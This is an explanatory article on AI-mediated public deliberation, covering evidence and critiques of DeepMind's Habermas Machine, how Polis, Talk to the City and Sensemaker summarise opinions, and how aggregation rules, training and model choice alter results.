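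The stronger wording is hard to justify. The slope is positive, as it would be if bias did matter, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.25. If the slope is in plain proportions, its central value would mean that the share of a group moving towards "agree" was 11 percentage points higher when all its statements leaned that way than when none did. That is about the size of the shift on asylum. The data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect twice as large. Noise in the measured positions adds to the uncertainty, because errors in a predictor tend to pull the estimated slope towards zero.

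Even with more data, the correlation could also miss a tilt common to all the discussions, because it depends on differences between them. If the machine tilted every statement slightly towards "agree" and every group moved a little in response, all the groups would have similar scores and similar shifts. The correlation could then be zero even though the machine had caused the whole movement.

The test also covers only slant toward agreement or disagreement. Two statements on asylum can express the same level of agreement while one focuses on the dangers refugees flee and the other on pressure on housing, or while one adds a proposal that nobody had made. Such choices can affect what readers conclude, but they would barely change the score.

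The main limitation is that every group in the assembly used the same mediator. The result is weak evidence that this machine's leanings do not explain these shifts. It doesn't show whether a mediator with different training data, a different prompt or a different aggregation rule would have left opinion on asylum at 39 per cent or moved it elsewhere. Researchers would have to vary the mediator's design to find out.

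### Objections to what the researchers measured

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts that the findings are statistically sound but objects to what the researchers counted as success. They measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another, or understood opposing views any better. A group may therefore have found wording that suits everyone while its members remain as bitterly divided as before. Sætra also doubts that people who never interact are deliberating at all.

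Tessler and colleagues had conceded part of this in the article, and Tessler went a little further at a public talk in Boston in February 2025. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) recounts that the political philosopher José Luis Martí asked him whether the machine helps people reach agreement by reasoning or merely refines agreement that already exists. Tessler answered that the method is "minimally deliberative" and that combining it with face-to-face discussion might keep more of what it loses. Asked about polarised topics such as Brexit, he said that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

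These answers narrow the claim to one that fits the data. But the measurements are still missing, and these experiments offer little guidance to a convener who wants people in a divided town to get along better.

People may also judge a machine's text differently from a person's. Sætra points out that participants who regard the machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically, and he calls for tests of whether people rate identical statements differently depending on who they think wrote them. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg made a related point in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary by the research group MINT, they argued that the machine's perceived objectivity may have influenced the ratings, and that trust in it may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the model's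 tuning. For instance, a participant who thinks the machine just adds up opinions would not think to ask who chose the rule for adding them up.

In the standard procedure, participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so the concern is fair. The effect could also be the opposite. Tessler and colleagues mention that some people object on principle to computers generating political ideas. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. A real consultation that advertises an AI mediator might therefore attract people who trust AI more than the general public does. Showing people the same statements under different labels would be inexpensive and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

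*Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (Nyhan and Titiunik, 2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, raised a broader objection to the Habermas Machine study and two others on public attitudes to democracy and partisan hostility. Its main argument is that all three studies look at the behaviour of individuals, while preventing the erosion of democracy requires "an equal focus on political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites" (quoted in Ball, *Critical mass*). Ball is harsher, and doubts that questionnaires and scenarios cut off from their social and historical setting can guide anyone through current politics.

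The experiments had no consequences outside the study. A group's approval of a statement on asylum, for example, was not going to change asylum policy. Participants therefore had little reason to bargain hard or exaggerate, and no party or lobby had a reason to interfere with the question or the model. This is a problem more for the conclusions people might draw from the measurements than for the measurements themselves. Tessler and colleagues say that in real use the machine should be part of a larger process with carefully selected participants, but they tested it without one. They also admit that it cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write.

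### Replications and later trials

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated either the comparison with human mediators or the convergence experiment. The main results recurred across several groups of participants, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the same researchers ran the same machine in the UK each time. The researchers expect the findings to carry over to other countries but have not tested this.

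The closest recent trial tested a different use of AI, preparing people for a discussion. Li and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind and include Michiel Bakker of the Habermas Machine team, randomly assigned American participants to one of three activities before a group discussion. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Then 1,173 people in 391 groups of three discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The chatbot took no part in the discussion and wrote no group statement.

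The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, an established scale that gives higher scores for justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected on their own. The average chatbot group did better than roughly 62 per cent of the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. People who had talked to the chatbot also reported more empathy for those on the other side.

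These are close to the outcomes that Sætra found missing in the earlier study, so researchers can evidently measure them. One weakness is that the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards a style of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with a second model's and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement.

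Other researchers have begun to reuse the data DeepMind released. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, uses data from the citizens' assembly because all its groups discussed the same questions. Such work can catch errors in the original analysis, but it cannot change the participants, the questions or the machine used in 2023.

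## How do Polis and Talk to the City summarise a crowd's opinions?

Polis and Talk to the City can summarise the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people in an opinion map, a display that groups participants or comments by similarity and labels the groups. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, writes one statement for a group of about five people to endorse. Polis calculates its map from people's votes on statements, without using the wording of those statements. Talk to the City uses a language model to sort what people wrote into topics. Sensemaker, a set of tools from Google, counts votes and uses a model to write the summary.

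### How Polis turns votes into a map

The non-profit Computational Democracy Project maintains Polis, which dates from 2012. Polis's makers released its code under an open licence after requests from Taiwan's government in 2016, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of experiments in public participation.

The convener asks an open question, such as how young people should have a say in local decisions. Participants answer in short statements, ideally with one idea each. They also vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. They cannot reply to one another. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains what the software does with the votes.

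Polis first arranges the votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. In a large conversation, more than 90 per cent of the cells may be empty because nobody votes on every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a threshold Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

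If there are 100 statements, each participant is represented by a list of 100 numbers, which is too many to plot directly. Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers. This method finds the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second combination that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. A participant's scores on the two combinations give their position on the map.

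People who have voted on few statements would land near the centre, because their rows consist mostly of averages. Polis therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For somebody who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

Two numbers can leave out much of the variation in people's votes. In a 2015 conversation in Taiwan about the ride-hailing company Uber, the first number accounted for 22 per cent of the variation and the second for 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent.

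Polis then uses k-means clustering to look for opinion groups among the points on the map. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates participants best on a standard measure. It therefore reports at least two groups, even when participants hardly disagree, and never more than five.

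The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* gives two purposes for this: helping participants see where they stand relative to others, and finding points of rough consensus.

### Group-informed consensus

To describe a group, Polis estimates how likely its members are to agree with each statement. The estimate is

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).

Passes count as votes, so they lower the rate. The added 1 and 2 stop very small samples from producing extreme results. A statement with no votes starts at 0.5, and a single agree vote raises it to 0.67 rather than 1.

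Suppose a conversation has two opinion groups, one of 100 people and one of 20, and everybody votes on statements X and Y.

| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 0.40 |
| Y | 60 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 62.5% | 0.43 |

A statement represents a group well if the group's members are much more likely than everyone else to agree with it. For X, the estimated rate of agreement is 81/102, or 0.79, in group 1 and 11/22, or 0.50, in group 2, so members of group 1 are about 1.6 times as likely to agree. Polis multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence and displays the statements that score highest for each group. If there is no suitable statement that the group agrees with, Polis shows one that the group rejects.

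To find common ground, Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates together. X scores 0.79 × 0.50, or about 0.40. Y scores 61/102 × 16/22 (0.60 × 0.73), or about 0.43. Y therefore ranks higher, although 15 fewer people agreed with it. Small and colleagues called this measure "group-aware consensus" in 2021, and it was later renamed "group-informed consensus". They say it helps protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority.

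For a fixed number of groups, ranking statements by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of the group rates. The earlier DeepMind system could apply the geometric mean to individuals by setting α to 1.

The rule gives a small group great influence. If all 20 members of group 2 had rejected X, X's score would have fallen to about 0.04, whatever the other 100 people thought. A convener may want this when the smaller group is a minority with a long-standing grievance, but it is harder to justify when the group is 20 people who agreed beforehand to vote the same way.

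The result also depends on how many groups the clustering finds. If Polis split group 1 into two groups of 50, each with the same proportion of agree votes as before, X would score 0.31 and Y 0.26. X would then rank higher without anyone changing a vote, because the larger group's preference for X would enter the product twice. Polis sets the number of groups automatically, but its designers chose the test it uses to do so and the range from two to five.

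### The choices that surround the arithmetic

The people who run a Polis conversation make several more decisions, starting with which question to ask. Small and colleagues advise against narrow or leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?", which leave participants too little to disagree about. The Habermas Machine experiments used only yes-or-no questions, so the two tools suit different consultations.

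The operator normally adds seed statements before participants write their own, so that the first people to arrive have something to vote on. These statements matter because about 90 per cent of participants vote but never write a statement, according to Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*. The paper warns that seed statements can have an outsized influence on the discussion. Statements submitted early also tend to collect more votes.

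The number of statements on a subject also affects the map, because principal component analysis looks for correlated votes. Twelve similar statements about buses will affect it more than one about schools. An operator could cause this by accident when writing the seed statements, and participants could do it deliberately. Small and colleagues mention the risk of people using this to entrench a divisive issue.

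Moderators decide which statements stay. Under strict moderation they approve each one before anyone else sees it, and otherwise they can remove it afterwards. In the Uber conversation, participants submitted nearly 200 statements, and 98 remained after moderators removed those they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The Polis team later changed its advice. The 2023 paper reports that the team has seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged a question's assumptions, and it recommends removing only abuse. Even deleting duplicates is risky, since a small change of wording can affect how people vote. In Taiwan, for example, Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve.

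The order in which statements appear is partly random. Each statement has a priority, and a higher priority means a better chance of being the next one shown:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated rate of agreement among all participants, P is the rate of passes, and N is the number of votes so far. E is larger for statements that help place people on the map. The last factor favours new statements. It falls from 9 to 2 over the first 15 votes, so after squaring, a new statement is about 20 times as likely to appear as an otherwise equal one with 15 votes.

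The formula uses overall agreement, not agreement within groups. All else being equal, Polis would show X about 40 per cent more often than Y, even though Y has the higher group-informed consensus. Small and colleagues describe this ordering as somewhat ad hoc and say the weights need more study.

Finally, the operator decides what participants see as they vote: the map, a simpler list of popular and divisive statements, or neither. Seeing the groups could influence how people vote, but as of 2021 nobody had studied this effect.

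### A language model reads the Polis data

Polis's automatic report is still close to raw data. Before a mayor can use it, somebody has to spend dozens of hours working out what the groups have in common and writing it up. In 2023 the Polis team and researchers at Anthropic tested whether the company's language model, Claude, could do some of this work. They used data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents had suggested ways to improve the area.

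At first, Claude could take in only part of the data at a time, so the researchers gave it batches of statements and merged the results. It produced a sensible list of topics. Its summaries were consistent with the team's own analysis but vague. For example, Claude wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without making clear whether the group's members wanted more or less help for addicts.

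A newer version could read the whole conversation at once, along with each group's votes, and its summaries were much more specific. The researchers tried two prompts. In one they asked for topics and then the groups' differences on each, and in the other they asked directly for points of consensus and division. Only the second summary mentioned immigration and trust in the media, and only the first mentioned harsher sentences for drug users. The paper gives one output for each prompt, so some of these differences may be random. But a council's idea of what divided the town would have depended on which summary it read.

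The second summary also lists investment in education as a point of consensus and more funding for schools as a point of division. Both could be true of particular statements, but a reader would have to look at the votes to find out.

Small and colleagues also asked Claude to write new statements that both groups might support. One was "Our differences make us stronger together", which almost anyone could agree with and which would not help a council decide anything. They say Claude's statements resemble the consensus statements they have seen in real conversations, but they did not ask any residents to vote on Claude's.

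Another experiment used a language model without the usual training as an assistant. Given a participant's earlier votes, it predicted whether that person would agree with another statement. Its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90 per cent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. Such predictions could fill the empty cells in the vote matrix better than averages do, but organisers may start using them instead of asking people. Small and colleagues say that replacing groups of people with simulations would be "catastrophic" for large-scale deliberation, and reject it on ethical and practical grounds. They add that predictions may be systematically wrong for people with unusual combinations of views.

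To check for political bias, the researchers had Claude vote on the statements. Its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive group, and the difference was statistically clear. Claude also passed less often than that group did, even though it has no experience of living in Bowling Green. The test measured only how Claude voted, and a model could favour one group's opinions and still summarise both fairly. Still, operators could easily use the test to compare models before choosing one.

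The paper also warns that models can invent details, and proposes showing each group the summary of its views so members can correct it. The team thinks participants should know if a model adds statements to a live conversation. But knowing might change how they vote, so one suggestion is to tell them at the start that some statements come from a model and identify those statements at the end.

These were mostly demonstrations, and the makers of Polis and Claude judged them largely by reading the results themselves. Current models would probably write better summaries, but the problem seen in the two prompts would remain, because somebody still has to decide what to ask the model for.

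### Talk to the City

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, works without votes. It accepts survey answers, interview transcripts, social media posts and other text, including statements from a Polis conversation. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, a 2023 paper on tools of this kind, explains that this is attractive because existing systems reach large numbers of people by limiting what participants can do, whereas a language model can handle open-ended conversation with very many people.

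*How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) divides the process into four steps. The first three use a language model. Suppose a hundred residents write about how young people should have a say, and one writes, "Let them vote at 16, but only if schools teach them how the council works. And put on a bus to the polling station."

1. The model reads all the responses and draws up a list of topics and subtopics, perhaps including "Voting age", "Civic education" and "Access to voting".
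2. It extracts claims from each response and files them under those topics. From this resident it might take three: the voting age should be 16, schools should teach how the council works, and the council should provide a bus. Each claim keeps a link to the original words.
3. It compares the claims within each topic and merges those it considers equivalent, keeping the links to everyone who made them.
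4. The software sorts the topics by the number of claims, draws charts and produces a web page on which readers can go from a topic to a claim to a quotation.

In this example, the second step dropped the words "only if". The resident supports votes at 16 conditionally, but the report could count them as an unconditional supporter. A different prompt might keep the condition by asking for longer claims, but those would be harder to merge with other people's. Readers who click the link can still see what the resident wrote.

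The third step involves a similar judgement, because "vote at 16" and "vote at 16 in local elections" might be one claim or two. Merging comes before sorting, so if forty people make the same point about buses, their topic could rank below one with five separate claims, unless the software counts the people behind each claim.

In an earlier version, the model extracted arguments first and the software then clustered similar ones, according to the AI Objectives Institute's archived project page, *Talk to the City*. Outside notes on the tool, also titled *Talk to the City*, identify the clustering method as BERTopic, which groups texts by their embeddings. Such clusters tend to reflect subject more than opinion. In their 2023 experiments, Small and colleagues found that a statement and its negation had almost identical embeddings, so arguments for and against letting 16-year-olds vote would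 probably land in the same cluster. In the newer version, the model sets the topics before it extracts any claims, so an unusual remark may have to fit a category based on other people's remarks.

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) shows how much control the creator of a Talk to the City report has. Each step that uses the model has a default prompt that the creator can edit. The Institute lists four settings as the most useful to change: the number of clusters, suggested themes for the main clusters, the length of quotations, and how readily the model merges similar claims. It recommends the tool to leaders who worry that asking narrow questions would impose a frame. But a leader who suggests the themes can impose a frame after people have answered, when they can no longer respond to it.

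Labels can also mislead. The same claims about schools could appear under "Civic education" or under "Are teenagers ready to vote?", and the second label makes them look like doubts about teenagers. The tool can also suggest why groups of respondents disagree, which goes beyond anything a respondent has written. In a trial with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, the model used the word "convict", which that community avoids. The Institute has also reported that up to a tenth of extracted opinions were redundant or in the wrong category.

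Turan and McKenzie warn that companies train their models to avoid offensive output, which may lead a model to soften or omit what some participants said. If a resident writes that teenagers are too stupid to vote, a faithful report has to include that opinion. Whoever edits the prompts can ask the model to be blunt but can't retrain it.

Turbo, a version of the tool, separates these roles more formally. The *tttc-turbo documentation* describes a "reporter", who uploads the data, may change the prompt and presses a button, and an engineer, who builds the underlying sequence of steps. Readers see the finished report and can flag a claim as inaccurate, miscategorised or not from the data, though only the last option worked when the documentation was written.

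### Sensemaker combines votes and model-written text

Sensemaker, a tool from Google's incubator Jigsaw, turns statements and votes into a report on topics, themes and areas of alignment, according to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*. Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2025) that the tool cut the time needed to compile a report from months to minutes.

In version 1.0.0 of Jigsaw's Sensemaking Tools, a language model identifies topics and subtopics, unless the user supplies them, and assigns each statement to one or more. It then writes a summary of each subtopic. According to the *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the software selects statements for the sections on common ground and differences of opinion using only their agree, disagree and pass counts, and ignores any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then puts the selected statements into prose, with citations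 that let readers check the originals. For the section on themes, the model reads all the statements in the subtopic, but not the votes, and describes up to five themes.

Keeping the selection separate from the writing is a sensible precaution, because it stops the model from presenting an unpopular statement as common ground. But the report's opening overview draws on the themes and does not refer to the sections on common ground and differences. An official who reads only the overview could learn what people wrote about but not which ideas had support.

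The percentages in the overview can also mislead. "Arts and Culture (17%)" means that 17 per cent of the statements concerned arts and culture. In a typical Polis conversation, one participant in ten writes statements, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people care about the subject. The agreement labels compare subtopics within the same conversation, so a subtopic can have "low" agreement even if people agreed about nearly everything.

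The documentation does not mention opinion groups when it explains how the software picks common ground. If the software pools all the votes, it would rank X above Y in the earlier example, whereas Polis ranks Y above X. A convener could then get a different list of common ground from the same votes by switching tools.

Jigsaw has since published a version of the code that handles free-text survey answers. It can conduct interviews with follow-up questions, extract quotations and score them for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity. By default, readers see the highest-scoring quotations first, so a resident who tells a good story appears above one who just says no. The operator can give the model a file of background information and hide chosen topics or opinions from the report.

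This version also writes propositions and ranks them with a "simulated jury", in which a model predicts how much participants would agree with each one. The Habermas Machine ranks drafts in a similar way, but its participants then rank the finalists themselves. Jigsaw suggests testing the winning propositions in a later poll. If the convener skips that poll, the result is close to what Small and colleagues rejected in 2023, a measure of public agreement made without the public's votes. Jigsaw describes the code as a proof of concept and no longer actively maintains it.

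### Arithmetic and interpretation

The same decisions come up in all three tools, but people make some of them and a formula or a model makes the others.

| Decision | Polis | Talk to the City | Sensemaker 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people respond to | Convener's question, seed statements and other participants' statements | Convener's question, or no question if the text already exists | Whatever the earlier consultation asked |
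| What drops out | Moderators remove statements | The model leaves out or merges claims | Agreement sections omit statements with fewer than 20 votes |
| How many groups or topics | A formula picks two to five groups of people | The model decides, within limits set in the prompt | The model decides, or the user supplies a list |
| What they are called | An analyst names them afterwards | The model, with suggestions from the report's creator | The model or the user |
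| What comes first | A weighted lottery orders the statements | Topics with the most claims | In the overview, the subtopics with the most statements |
| Choice of language model | None in the 2021 system | GPT-4 by default | Any model that the user connects |

Anyone with the votes and group memberships can recalculate statement Y's score of 0.43, or see how it changes with a different number of groups or an average in place of the product. This openness helps expose mistakes. In 2021, Small and colleagues reported a bug in the formula that moves infrequent voters outwards on the map. The software counted statements that moderators had deleted as ones the person had voted on, so this outward adjustment almost disappeared in heavily moderated conversations. They could say exactly which positions the bug affected and in which direction.

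Nobody can check a language model's reading in the same way. The prompts may be public and every quotation may link to its source, but no formula shows why the model put a remark under "Civic education" or treated two claims as equivalent. A second run may also give a different answer. Jigsaw says that statements end up in the same topics about 90 per cent of the time when nothing changes between runs.

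Polis does not record why anyone agreed with a statement. Two residents may both vote for a bus to the polling station, one to help young voters and the other to help pensioners, and the vote matrix records the same +1 for each. A model that processes their written explanations can distinguish these reasons. It can also group twelve statements about buses that make the same point, whereas Polis treats them as twelve separate columns.

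Polis also relies on interpretation. Its software finds groups 0 and 1, and then a person reads the representative statements and names the groups "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber". That person also chooses which findings go at the top of the report. For a convener considering a language model for this job, the relevant comparison is with a human analyst, who also has opinions and may take dozens of hours. But an analyst can explain a choice of label to the council and answer for it. If a model produced the label, the council would have to ask whoever wrote the prompt, and that person may not know why the model produced it.

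## How much does the result change when the mediator's design changes?

Suppose an AI mediator has three candidate statements on the voting age. Statement A would let 16-year-olds vote in all elections, B would let them vote in local elections only, and C would keep the age at 18. Three of five residents rank the statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

A beats both B and C three to two, so the Schulze method picks A. A Borda count gives a statement two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets six points, all from the three residents who rank it first. B gets three points from those residents and four from the other two, so B wins seven to six. B also wins under a rule that protects the worst-placed resident, because it is the only statement that nobody ranks last.

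If the model never writes B, A beats C by three to two under both Schulze and Borda, because three residents rank A above C and two rank C above A. A designer who chose the Borda count because it rewards compromise gets the same result as one who chose majority rule, since B, the compromise, is not on the ballot. The rule that protects the worst-placed resident produces a tie, as each remaining statement is somebody's last choice. C also affects the Borda result, although nobody ranks it first. If the model writes only A and B, A wins the Borda count by three to two.

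The example proves that design can change a result, but how often it does depends on how real people rank real drafts. A change of design could affect the text of the statement, the opinions people hold afterwards, or any decision that follows, and most of the evidence is about the text.

### The rule and the objective

The most direct test of the aggregation rule comes from DeepMind's 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Bakker and colleagues used the same model to draft statements but chose among the drafts by three rules: the highest average predicted score, the highest product of predicted scores, and the highest predicted score for the unhappiest member. They then applied the same three measures to the ratings participants gave. They expected each rule's statements to do best on that rule's own measure, but none did. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, statements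 chosen for the highest average pleased the unhappiest member more than statements chosen to please that member.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that drafts with a high average also tended to satisfy dissenters. If so, the rules would often favour similar drafts. Errors in the predictions may explain the reversal. A rule that uses only the lowest of four or five predicted scores depends on a single prediction, whereas errors partly cancel out in an average. The experiment was probably also small, since the participant numbers for the study's other evaluations leave about 290 people for this one. It could therefore have missed a modest difference.

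The result is therefore weak evidence that the rule makes little difference in groups like these. It also doesn't cover the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine now uses. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the Schulze method with another ranking rule for choosing statements in similar groups, though one could easily have been missed because the literature is growing fast.

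DeepMind has released its participants' rankings, so anyone could start by applying the Schulze method, a Borda count and a worst-placed rule to the same ballots and counting how often the winners differ. The choice of rule would hardly matter for such groups, at least in the final vote, if the winners differed in one round in fifty, but it would matter a good deal if they differed in one round in three.

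A designer can also change what the system counts as a good statement. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes scoring each draft on four things: how many people would endorse it, how well it covers the main clusters of opinion, how well it represents minority clusters, and how much important criticism it leaves out. The score is a weighted sum, with the last item subtracted. Suppose draft P scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.5 for coverage, draft Q scores 0.7 and 0.9, and they tie on the other two items. If endorsement has nine times the weight of coverage, P wins by 0.77 to 0.72. With equal weights, Q wins by 0.80 to 0.65. Zaghouani says the weights encode normative assumptions and wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for them in advance. The proposal is a blueprint with tests planned for each component, so it does not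 yet show how much the weights would matter.

### Training, selection and the choice of model

Researchers can estimate what a component contributes by removing it and comparing the results, a method called ablation. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that ablations in their 2024 experiments indicated that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. But the simulated election includes both the reward model's predictions and the rule that combines them, the Schulze method. Removing both at once cannot show whether the Schulze method worked any better than picking the draft with the best average predicted score.

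The 2022 study made a similar comparison between four systems based on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which wrote statements from the same participants' opinions. One was fine-tuned and chose the best of 16 drafts, one was fine-tuned but wrote a single draft, and two relied on prompts alone. The table covers only the questions that had divided a group.

| System | Statements less divisive than the original position | Rounds with a statement that everyone supported |
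|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, one draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Choosing among 16 drafts raised the share of rounds with unanimous support by nine percentage points, while fine-tuning alone made no visible difference. Fine-tuning had the larger effect on individual ratings. By the study's regression estimates, it raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49 per cent compared with prompting, and the selection step added only 13 per cent. On topics outside the training data, the increases were 42 per cent for fine-tuning and 30 per cent for selection. So which component matters more depends on whether the designer wants everybody to accept the statement or wants people to agree with it more strongly on average.

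Training also mattered more than size. A fine-tuned system with 1.4 billion parameters beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model in about three quarters of comparisons, though its training data came from work with the larger model, which gave it an advantage. The large fine-tuned system still beat the small one 59 per cent of the time.

These figures measure approval, but statements with fairly similar approval can take different positions. Bakker and colleagues print what several systems wrote on whether the government should subsidise house prices, an example chosen at random from the divisive questions. Four of the five participants were in favour, at least conditionally. The best-of-16 system wrote one sentence supporting subsidies and then copied one participant's whole paragraph, including the remark that subsidies should not become "a handout to the idle". The system prompted with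 examples lightly edited the paragraph of a different participant, who wanted a minimum pay threshold. The system prompted without examples wrote that the government should not subsidise house prices, and gave no reasons.

All three mediators used the same underlying model and the same five opinions, so differences in training, prompting and selection, along with chance in drafting, determined whose opinion was presented as the group's. One example cannot show how common this is. Bakker and colleagues worry that people may treat good writing as a reason to agree, which would give confident or authoritative writers more influence over the statement.

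Another example, on banning smoking in the home, compares the fine-tuned system with and without the selection step. The single-draft statement proposed a ban in homes with children. The best-of-16 statement rejected any ban in the home and did not mention children, although two of the four participants had specifically objected to smoking near them. It still received higher average agreement, 5.5 out of 7 against 4.0 for the single-draft statement. The reward model was trained to predict agreement, and people can agree with a statement that leaves out something they said.

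Tessler and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro only with their reward model, so it remains unknown whether participants would prefer statements from a mediator built entirely on Gemini or on one of the much stronger models available now.

### Minority and unusual views in summaries

Tools that summarise hundreds of opinions often have no election, simulated or real, so the model's own selection determines which opinions appear in the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 language models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions about subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored summaries by all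 18 models.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked each writer whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used embeddings to pick out opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random in the same proportions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

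The gaps are larger than they look, because the judge's scale covers comparisons as well as ratings, and the original five-point ratings occupy only its middle half, from 0.25 to 0.75. A gap of 0.08 is worth about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 about 0.2. The best and worst models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented people. On tariffs, then, holding a minority view could reduce how well a summary represented someone by about as much as having a much worse model write it.

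Fewer than one in ten of the opinions in the two minority sets, those from people who felt outnumbered and those that were unusual, appeared in both. Many people who felt outnumbered had written fairly ordinary opinions, such as that they were unsure and wanted more data. People with unusual opinions often didn't know their opinions were unusual. One thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. A designer who protects one of these groups may therefore do little for the other.

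The judge model is a weak point. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), though much better than those of the best general-purpose model (about 0.20). It might also give vague opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, since "I'm not sure" gives it little to match. The random comparison cannot rule this out, because it mixes vague and clear opinions. Asking people with minority views to rate the summaries themselves would be a better test.

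Even a fair one-page summary of a thousand opinions cannot give every rare view as much space as a common one, so some gap is to be expected. The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their share, but it worked with groups of about five whose members could object to a draft. Its result is therefore weak evidence that a single summary of a thousand opinions would treat minorities as well.

The researchers found no meaningful effect from changing the order in which a model received the opinions, although their introduction lists order bias among the problems they identified. Summary scores improved as a model received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

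*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points out that minority viewpoints are often scarce in the training data as well as in the summaries. The training data may be part of the problem, and if so, a better prompt may only partly correct the summaries.

Research on other kinds of text suggests that changing the model can also change the slant of a summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested models on news interviews and product reviews. Most of them changed the framing of the original, for example from neutral to negative, in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries, but one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) also reports that framing in news summaries varies considerably with the topic and with the model's size and training.

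Political slant can vary too. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the AI summaries offered by web browsers usually toned down partisan articles, some browsers more than others. They toned down pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. In a public consultation, toning down comments would misreport how strongly people feel, and if it affected one side more than the other, that side would look less committed than it is. The rates may differ in a consultation, since a news article is very different from a resident's paragraph, but a convener who switches models has reason to compare the summaries before and after.

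### People whose preferences the model predicts badly

A wrong prediction can change the winner even when every draft is fair. In the opening example, three of the five residents favour A. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one of them would put B first, B beats A by three to two and wins under the Schulze method, though the residents' own vote could later correct the mistake.

Random errors in predicting preferences would sometimes help a resident's favourite and sometimes hurt it. Errors that mainly affect one group are more serious because they reduce that group's influence across consultations. Tessler and colleagues therefore say in their 2026 paper that a fair reward model should be equally accurate for everyone. They warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who most naturally write in non-standard English or another language. This warning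 draws on research into other language models, and there seem to be no published figures on the Habermas Machine's accuracy by dialect.

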